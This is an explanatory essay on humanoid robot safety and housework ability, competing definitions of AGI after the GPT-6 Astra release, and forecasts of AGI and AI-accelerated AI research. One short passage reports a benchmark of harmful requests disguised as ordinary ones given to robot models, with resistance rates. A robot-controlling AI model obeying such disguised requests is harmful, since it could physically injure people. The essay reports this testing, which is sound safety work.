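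The danger comes partly from size. If a robot is twice as tall as another with the same proportions and materials, it has eight (2³) times the mass, and its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Its fall releases 16 times the energy, because it also falls from twice the height. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 600 joules if it falls flat, roughly the same as a bowling ball dropped from 10 metres. Small humanoids that seem harmless are therefore poor evidence that large ones are safe.

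Two-legged robots can also injure people by falling. Most machines have an emergency switch that cuts the power. This stops a robot on wheels, but a two-legged robot collapses, possibly onto the person who pressed the switch. When a two-legged robot stumbles, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover, and if it falls anyway, its metal legs may swing out fast enough to injure someone.

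Engineers usually keep people safe from an industrial robot with a fence or with sensors that stop it when someone approaches. Leaving out allowances for measurement error, the distance at which it has to begin reacting is

distance = *v*ₚ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + *d*

Here *v*ₚ is the person's walking speed, *t*ᵣ the time the robot takes to react, *t*ₛ the time it then takes to stop, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed and *d* the distance it covers while braking. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at 1. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in half a second over 25 centimetres, the required separation is about 1.3 metres. If it had to wait three seconds for a language model's output before braking, the separation would be almost 9 metres, which is longer than most rooms. A faster and simpler system therefore has to control the emergency stop, whatever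 model does the planning.

According to Parada, Gemini Robotics 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot if they come too close. This would suit a factory, but a carer cannot stop whenever a patient comes near. A robot that helps people wash or stand would need soft surfaces, strict limits on force and a way to sense how hard it is pressing. Brooks's argument about touch seems stronger for this kind of care than for keys and peanut butter.

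People may also give a robot dangerous instructions. Google DeepMind has published a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier robotics model, according to 凤凰网科技. A robot that obeyed one of the remaining 0.5% could still do physical harm.

Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, has dealt with the safety problem by keeping its robots physically separate from workers. A reader who appeared to speak for the company told Brooks that safety standards needed to expand to cover humanoids and that this work was under way. Brooks expects many future robots to have wheels and two-fingered grippers. He thinks people will still call them humanoids because the meaning of the word will change, as the meaning of "self-driving" did. Such a robot would be safer and probably cheaper than one with legs,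 and could do most chores in a house without stairs.

### How much housework can a robot do unaided?

Housework was the most common job among the human-like characters that Osawa and colleagues studied, and companies have begun to sell humanoids for it. In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid priced at $20,000. The company offered to have an employee control NEO remotely through a virtual-reality headset for chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO around that time, an employee controlled everything she saw it do. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

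Much better models have come out since then, so a robot of late 2026 may well need less help. Each remote-controlled session also gives the company a recording it can use to train the robot to do the chore alone. But remote control makes videos of home robots hard to interpret, because a robot controlled by a person looks just like one working by itself. A buyer would need to know how much of the time a person is in control, and how often the robot gets stuck when nobody is.

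Vacuuming is the chore that machines most clearly do on their own. Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company that Brooks co-founded, has been on sale since 2002, though someone still has to clear loose items off the floor first. It does this one job without arms or much intelligence, so it doesn't depend on general-purpose AI.

Current robots can do some laundry tasks. Holson says folding towels and T-shirts suits them because it needs little force and only a simple pinching grip, and an error of 1 to 3 centimetres does not matter. His harder challenge was to hang up a man's shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and to fasten at least one button. Gemini Robotics 2 has enabled a humanoid to walk, crouch and stretch to tidy a cluttered room, but slowly. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that, by Google's own figures, its robots were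 still clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

Washing-up shows how reliable an unattended robot would have to be. If a household used 25 dishes a day and a robot handled each one correctly 96% of the time, as Apollo 2 did with brackets, the robot would make about seven mistakes a week. If one mistake in seven broke something, the household would lose a dish every week, and someone would have to sweep up the pieces. The 96% figure is probably too high for dishes, because they are wet, fragile and of many different shapes, and the best general model succeeds in only 41% of trials on XDOF's real robot.

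A robot at the end of 2026 can therefore vacuum a floor by itself and do parts of the laundry and tidying if someone is available to help. It cannot yet take over the housework of an ordinary home, which Andrew does from his first day with the family.

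## Has AGI already arrived?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Researchers had disagreed since at least 2023 about whether AGI had arrived, and much of the disagreement is over which test a machine has to pass.

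### What OpenAI's leaders said

Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but stopped short of declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf, according to Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. NDTV points out that OpenAI's official documents on Astra cover its abilities, safety measures and security risks without formally declaring AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributes the claim that AGI has arrived to the company, but this probably reflects what Brockman said at the briefing.

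Brockman also said that AGI was no longer a "contractual trigger" for OpenAI and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A formal declaration of AGI would once have affected the company's agreement with Microsoft, but apparently it would now change nothing, so OpenAI has less reason to say exactly what would count as AGI.

His main evidence was that Astra can use a computer as a person does. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he had expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in pieces. Computer use makes a model more general because the model can work with almost any program without an engineer first building a connection to it. But a model that can open a spreadsheet may not know what should go in it.

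Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did call AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" that week. He said it on the Sources podcast, in an episode that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September, so he was not replying to Brockman. In the same interview, according to the Australian magazine Information Age, he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. He dismissed the term without denying that the machine existed. He had already called AGI "not a super-useful term" the year before, as Fortune (2025) reported. He still uses it, though. At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to invent new things that matter, which he called "very AGI-like", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

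Altman had been more specific in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. He called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but said it did not keep learning from new things it found in use, which he felt should be part of an AGI (The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025)). Astra can keep notes, but its weights don't change during use, so it does not meet Altman's condition for an AGI unless notes count as learning.

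Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia and OpenAI both gain from such announcements. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These interests are a good reason not to take the executives' word for it, but they aren't evidence of what Astra can or can't do.

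Walsh also said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His prediction holds for handling real objects, since Astra completed only about a fifth of trials on XDOF's two-armed robot. Trivial failures are harder to find in desk work. Astra has trouble with sudoku when it can't write out its reasoning, which might count if the eight-year-old is good at sudoku.

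Journalists writing about the release on the same day gave three different versions of OpenAI's definition of AGI. Franzen quoted the charter's "most economically valuable work". Forlini paraphrased this as *all* such work, which is much stricter, since a machine would fail if there were one job it couldn't do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked of that version, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

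### Did AGI arrive in 2023, or is it still missing something?

According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, about three years before Brockman did. Agüera y Arcas says that once a model has language, the set of things people can ask of it "becomes open-ended". On this view, the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, and Astra is a more skilful one.

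The essay was right that AI systems gained breadth before skill, and that the two are separate. But most definitions of AGI also require roughly human-level performance, and in 2023 Morris and colleagues rated chatbots below competent adults on most cognitive tasks. The essay's standard implies that AGI was, for a while, too unreliable to do most jobs.

Ben Goertzel comes close to conceding that AGI has arrived when he complains that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, because a machine that could do whatever one researcher does at a desk would be roughly human-level. His other complaint, that it lacks a creative spark, looks weaker now than it did in September, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof. Most people would call a new proof of that kind creative. Goertzel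 could answer that mathematicians had already posed the problem, and that inventing a good question takes a different kind of creativity. METR's results give him some support, since its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

Joscha Bach sets a much higher standard. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason better than people after reading far less. No human could pass that test, so failing it can't show that a machine is below the human level.

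His complaint about efficiency is more persuasive in the form used by ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The organisation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI to play its games. Yet with its maker's memory features, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. People still use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity costs about 0.6 cents for a 90-minute session, while Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000. This comparison is unfair to Astra because its price covers much more than electricity. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world. Games on a screen also can't test physical skills such as riding a bicycle, which the definition includes.

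Melanie Mitchell told Science Friday that the term AGI assumes humans have something like general intelligence, which she thinks is "not really true". She thinks people have specific kinds of intelligence that suit the environments they live in. This seems right, but researchers can still test whether a machine matches people at the things people do, though the answer will depend on which of those things they include.

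Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, doubts that AGI will arrive at a particular moment. In an interview for *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025), he said that because AI develops so unevenly, "there might never be such a moment". Suppose a machine matches people at mathematics one year, at running a project three years later and at clearing a kitchen ten years after that. Any date in between could count as the arrival of AGI. Waiting for the last ability would not identify when the machine became equal to people, because by then it might be far better than them at everything else.

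Bengio's position fits the evidence best. Some of his examples are out of date, such as his remark in 2025 that AI planned "at the level of a child", but AI's abilities are still uneven. AI can settle famous problems in mathematics, yet the best agents tested in July failed at more than four-fifths of ordinary freelance projects. Brockman's view that AGI came in pieces is nearly the same, but he thinks enough of the pieces are now in place.

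### Scoring ten human abilities

A test that measures each ability separately can show this unevenness. The best-known attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Bengio and Marcus. Its standard for AGI is the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult, and its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

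The researchers chose ten broad abilities and divided each into narrower ones, with questions or tasks adapted from human tests. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
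| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or event later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
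| Speed | Reading or reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 more than doubled the total but gained nothing on long-term memory storage. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only these two models, and no score for Astra seems to have appeared since. Astra would surely gain points for on-the-spot reasoning, given its results on ARC-AGI-3. Its memory score would depend on whether the testers let it keep notes. Without any points for memory storage, it could score at most 90, even with perfect scores on everything else, so it could not be an AGI by this definition.

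According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an advantage of this method is that psychologists had already fixed the list of abilities in earlier work, so a company cannot narrow it to those its model is good at. But the definition does not specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step, which greatly affects how useful the system is.

The total is harder to defend than the separate scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent, even if it does well in other areas. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the simple average, because it lets strength in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes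 the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

That seems too harsh. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had no general intelligence. But he could not live independently, and he would have struggled in any job that required him to remember last week. A zero for memory is therefore a better reason to doubt that a model can replace an employee than to deny that it is intelligent.

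The pass mark of 100 is also strange. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the use of contrapposto, a way of posing figures in sculpture, and the mathematics goes up to calculus. Many well-educated adults would lose marks on these, though nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

Bodies do not affect the score, by design. The ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory ones in the human model, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the opposite choice. It scores a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each area and combines the results as

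generality = 0.5 × (average score for thinking) + 0.5 × (score for sensing and moving)

A program with full marks for thinking and none for sensing and moving scores 0.5 under this system but passes under the other, even though both draw on the same theory of human abilities. If the program could also control a robot moderately well, it would score 0.75.

### Applying OpenAI's charter with and without a body

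The charter raises the same problem, because "most economically valuable work" could mean all paid work or only work done at a computer. *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, helps show how much this matters. They used US government surveys that describe what people do in each occupation, and ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers were outdoors every day or operating vehicles or machinery was very important to the job. They concluded that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely at home. Those jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages.

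Take "most" to mean more than half, and let *s* be the share of all paid work that software can do without a body. If the software outperforms people at a fraction *q* of that work, it passes the test for all paid work when

*s* × *q* > 0.5

Even a perfect program, with *q* = 1, reaches only 0.37 if we count jobs and 0.46 if we count wages, so it fails by either measure. If we count only computer work, *s* no longer matters and the program needs *q* > 0.5.

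The perfect program falls just short of half of all wages, and the estimate is rough. Dingel and Neiman classified whole jobs, so their estimate leaves out work that could be done from home within other jobs, such as the records a ward nurse writes. To reach half of all wages, the program would need to take over work worth about 7% of the wages in those other jobs (4 ÷ 54), which seems possible. To reach half of all jobs, it would need to take over about 21% of the work in them (13 ÷ 63). On the other hand, the estimate counts most teaching as possible from home, which may be generous, judging by young children's online lessons in 2020. The share of jobs that can be done from home is also lower in poorer countries, where more people do manual work.

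Astra is imperfect, so these details don't qualify it as AGI on the wider reading. If it outperformed people at exactly half of the work they can do from home, that work would make up about 18% of all American jobs, or 23% of wages. Developers can connect it to a robot, but at its present success rates that would add very little.

On the narrower reading, Astra might qualify, though nobody has shown that it does. Fried reports that it can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D scene and draft a tax return, but that it remains unclear how well it handles such work in practice without critical errors. OpenAI also left one of its own tests of economically valuable work out of the launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The agents that did badly on freelance projects in July were older than Astra, and many of those projects involved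 design, audio or animation, so a model could fail at them and still outperform people at most paperwork and programming. But in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, no model met the standard expected of an employee, which is a reason for doubt even about office work.

Data would satisfy both readings, since he can do nearly every job on his ship, including the physical ones. Andrew probably would too by the end of his life, though Asimov never shows him in most occupations. HAL could satisfy only the reading limited to computer work. It is doubtful that C-3PO would satisfy either, because he translates superbly but rarely does anything else, and he is clumsy with his hands.

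If Brockman is right about Astra, then, his claim applies to a machine like HAL, not one like Data. Altman also seems to treat the two as separate achievements. In a summer 2026 interview, he said AGI was very close but robots were still two or three years from a breakthrough like ChatGPT's, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

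## When do forecasters expect AGI, and on what evidence?

Sam Altman's separate dates for AGI and for robots show why forecasts are hard to compare. Forecasts made in November 2026 for something like AGI run from 2027 to 2040, while in 2023 AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every job by 2116. Much of this spread arises because people are predicting different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may mean by AI "timelines", including the date when AI takes over AI research and the date when it has some effect on the physical world.

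Forecasters mostly use four methods. They extend a trend in what AI can do, estimate how much AI speeds up its own development, survey researchers, or pool many people's guesses on a prediction website.

### Extending the trend in task length

The most popular trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI agent completes with a given chance of success. If the horizon is *h* today, an AI needs a horizon of *H* to do some job, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, then

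waiting time = *D* × log₂(*H* ÷ *h*)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. To get from 1 hour to 8 hours, for example, takes three.

A starting point is the horizon for 80% success, which reached three hours in April 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). This standard is stricter than 50% success, so the tasks are shorter. The target horizon is more of a guess. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the horizon required for this from three years of work to one. It also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

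A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to grow 667-fold to reach it, which takes about 9.4 doublings. Reaching three working years takes about 11 doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches one year of work | Horizon reaches three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | February 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 5.5 months | August 2030 | April 2031 |
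| 7 months | October 2031 | September 2032 |

The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the length of the target task. Tripling the task length delays the date by less than a year, but changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7 delays it by more than two and a half years. The date also depends on the success rate required. The newest models can reportedly finish about a week's work half the time, and if that task length doubles every 3.6 months from November 2026, it will reach a working year in about July 2028.

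All these dates are based on a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in May 2028 instead of June 2029. It would also become infinite after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. An infinite horizon would only mean that longer tasks were no harder for the AI than for a person. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether the doubling time will shorten like this.

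They also don't know which horizon to use as the target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call both problems "huge weaknesses" of their own method and admit that there may be no finite horizon at which AI could replace programmers. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers. Because METR's tasks are mostly software, even a one-year horizon on them would be little evidence that AI could do design work, and no evidence that it could do plumbing.

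So far, people who extended this trend have tended to underestimate progress. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at CBMM, an MIT research centre, a speaker assumed a doubling time of about seven months and projected that models would complete a full day's work with 50% success in early 2027. Models passed that level well before the end of 2026.

Mertens and colleagues made a broader but more modest forecast by extrapolating from workers' evaluations of text-based tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at over 70%. If the trend continues, models will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030, though only at "minimally sufficient" quality.

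### How much does AI speed up AI research?

A steady trend would be a poor guide if AI were speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence of this, with access to internal data and staff, and published its results on 5 November 2026.

METR used an internal Anthropic index that combines many test results into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. The plausible range for this speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8 times. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the range widened to between 1.1 and 2.9, and the low end would mean almost no acceleration.

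METR then offered what it called a guess, that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. It had also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version leaves out the evidence.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). This is more impressive than it seems because, as Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, progress also depends on data and computing power, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase, and the easiest ideas are found first. AI therefore has to make research work go much more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

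Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Some other evidence of acceleration comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 at the end. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, but not how much the agents help them.

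### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report persuaded several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, the AI Futures Project gave forecasts for two milestones:

- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors think this will probably arrive in 2027.
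- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give this a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The second milestone is closer to AGI, though far above the ordinary human level. "Virtually all tasks" may not include manual work, since Lifland and colleagues also describe this AI as one that could automate all white-collar work. It would be more capable than HAL but might not be able to do manual work such as clearing a table.

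Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029. The group now gets its dates for that milestone in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
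| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up from each extra point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

Most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, and two of the results depend on staff reports that may be too favourable, which makes the agreement between the methods less reassuring. The full model also appears to have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but could not reach a firm conclusion. If METR's estimate is too high, the model may have been roughly right in August.

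Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. He once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that he now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

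Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI still shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so they often value new concepts more than another proof. AI companies mainly want a training method that works, and an agent can look for one by repeatedly combining known ideas and testing the results.

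The comparison holds only in part. A proof takes little time or money to check, while a large training run takes weeks and a great deal of money, so an AI doing AI research could not try ideas as freely as one doing mathematics. Patel also says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he doesn't think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He had argued for a year and a half that the models are less productive because they can't learn as people do. His dates therefore depend on human or AI researchers solving that problem.

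Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also suspects some people are now overreacting to METR's report.

### What do Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is equally likely to come before or after 2040. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

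The 13-year gap between the 2027 and 2040 forecasts exaggerates the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil, because the dates refer to different events, and full automation is a much bigger change than automating AI research. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot.

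Their main dispute is over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly by finding better methods, without more chips or more real-world data. Suppose the first doubling of its ability takes six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times are then 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of doublings fits into a year. But if good ideas become harder to find faster than the AI becomes better at finding them, each doubling might take 50% longer than the last. The first four would then take about four years, and progress would keep slowing.

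Erdil thinks the evidence for a rapid loop is too weak to give it more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. METR's report doesn't settle this, because it shows that AI probably speeds up research at a company that keeps adding chips, while the dispute is over how far AI could go without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and present weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to "melt away relatively quickly".

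Forecasters also interpret benchmark results differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who expects AGI late need not expect slow progress on benchmarks, because they may consider benchmarks less informative about AGI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland.

Erdil has a historical reason for expecting a longer wait. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier podcast episode, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. Engines supplied more horsepower, but the economy changed because farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at around the same time. An automated economy would similarly need many things besides very clever AI. This is a strong argument about full automation but a weaker one against an early date for AGI, which could exist in a data centre while most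 of the economy carried on as before. Even Erdil's dates have moved closer since then, judging by the episode's title.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys of researchers gave much later dates, though most are now several years old. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the median respondent saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050, rising to nine in ten by 2075.

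*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They predicted when machines could outperform humans at every possible task without help. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, before ChatGPT, the date for 50% had been 2060.

They also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the date for even odds was 2116. That is 69 years later than for every task, which makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task better than people could surely do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that the later date includes the time businesses would need to adopt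 the machines. But respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore adoption. A likelier reason is that "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons, carpenters and nurses, while "every task" is too abstract to bring anything physical to mind. If so, the researchers surveyed may share Rodney Brooks's doubt about bodies.

A forecast date like 2047 is not precise. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the choice of statistics also matters. Each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to those points and then combine thousands of curves. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the mean is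 40% but the median is 20%.

A similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 included a question about when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

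More recent surveys cover narrower questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public every month. The experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress fitted best, and their average answer was 23%. Early reports misread this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, as the correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows. The two are different because someone who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

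In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed American adults and its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's employees see the newest models first, but they also have motives to believe in them. Their work is mostly done at a desk, so both groups might be right about their own jobs.

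### The robot and the model car

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record, has a well-known question about "general AI" that requires a robot. A single system has to do all of the following:

- hold its own in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to find out whether it is human
- assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or something equivalent, from the printed instructions, using suitable robot arms
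- average at least 90% on a large exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

The system must also be unified, so that it could, for example, describe its progress while building the car. A separate chatbot and factory robot packaged together would not qualify.

Metaculus has another question about "weakly general AI", with a shorter conversation test, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game, none of which needs a robot. In early 2025 the median forecast was roughly 2027 for this weaker question and 2031 for the one with the model car. Both forecasts were once much later. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for tests of this kind fell from 50 years away to five, even when the test included robotics.

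We can't attribute the whole four-year gap to the robot task, because the stronger question also has harder written tests. But those tests have since become easy for language models, so assembling the car is now probably the main obstacle. Even the best general model still fails most trials on XDOF's two-armed robot, where the tasks are simpler than fitting small parts together in the right order.

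A machine could pass the test and still be nothing like Andrew, because a laboratory could prepare the table, light it well, prevent the interruptions common in a home, and repeat the attempt until it worked.

### When will robots do housework and manual jobs?

AGI forecasters seldom predict when robots will do housework. Erdil is a partial exception, since he expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Folding is one of the easiest chores for a robot, so a robot that can do it is still far from being able to run a home.

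Brooks gave the most specific dates in January 2018, when he published a list of predictions that he has promised to review every year until 2050. For most of them he gave the year before which he thought something would *not* happen:

| What robots would be able to do | Not before |
|---|---|
| Find their way around almost any American home, including stairs and clutter, in a laboratory demonstration | 2026 |
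| Do the same as an expensive product | 2030 |
| Do the same as an affordable product | 2035 |
| Help elderly people with several physical needs, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 |
| Seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |

The first three concern only moving around, so by his reckoning an affordable robot that also cooks and cleans would come after 2035. These dates may seem early for someone so critical of humanoids.

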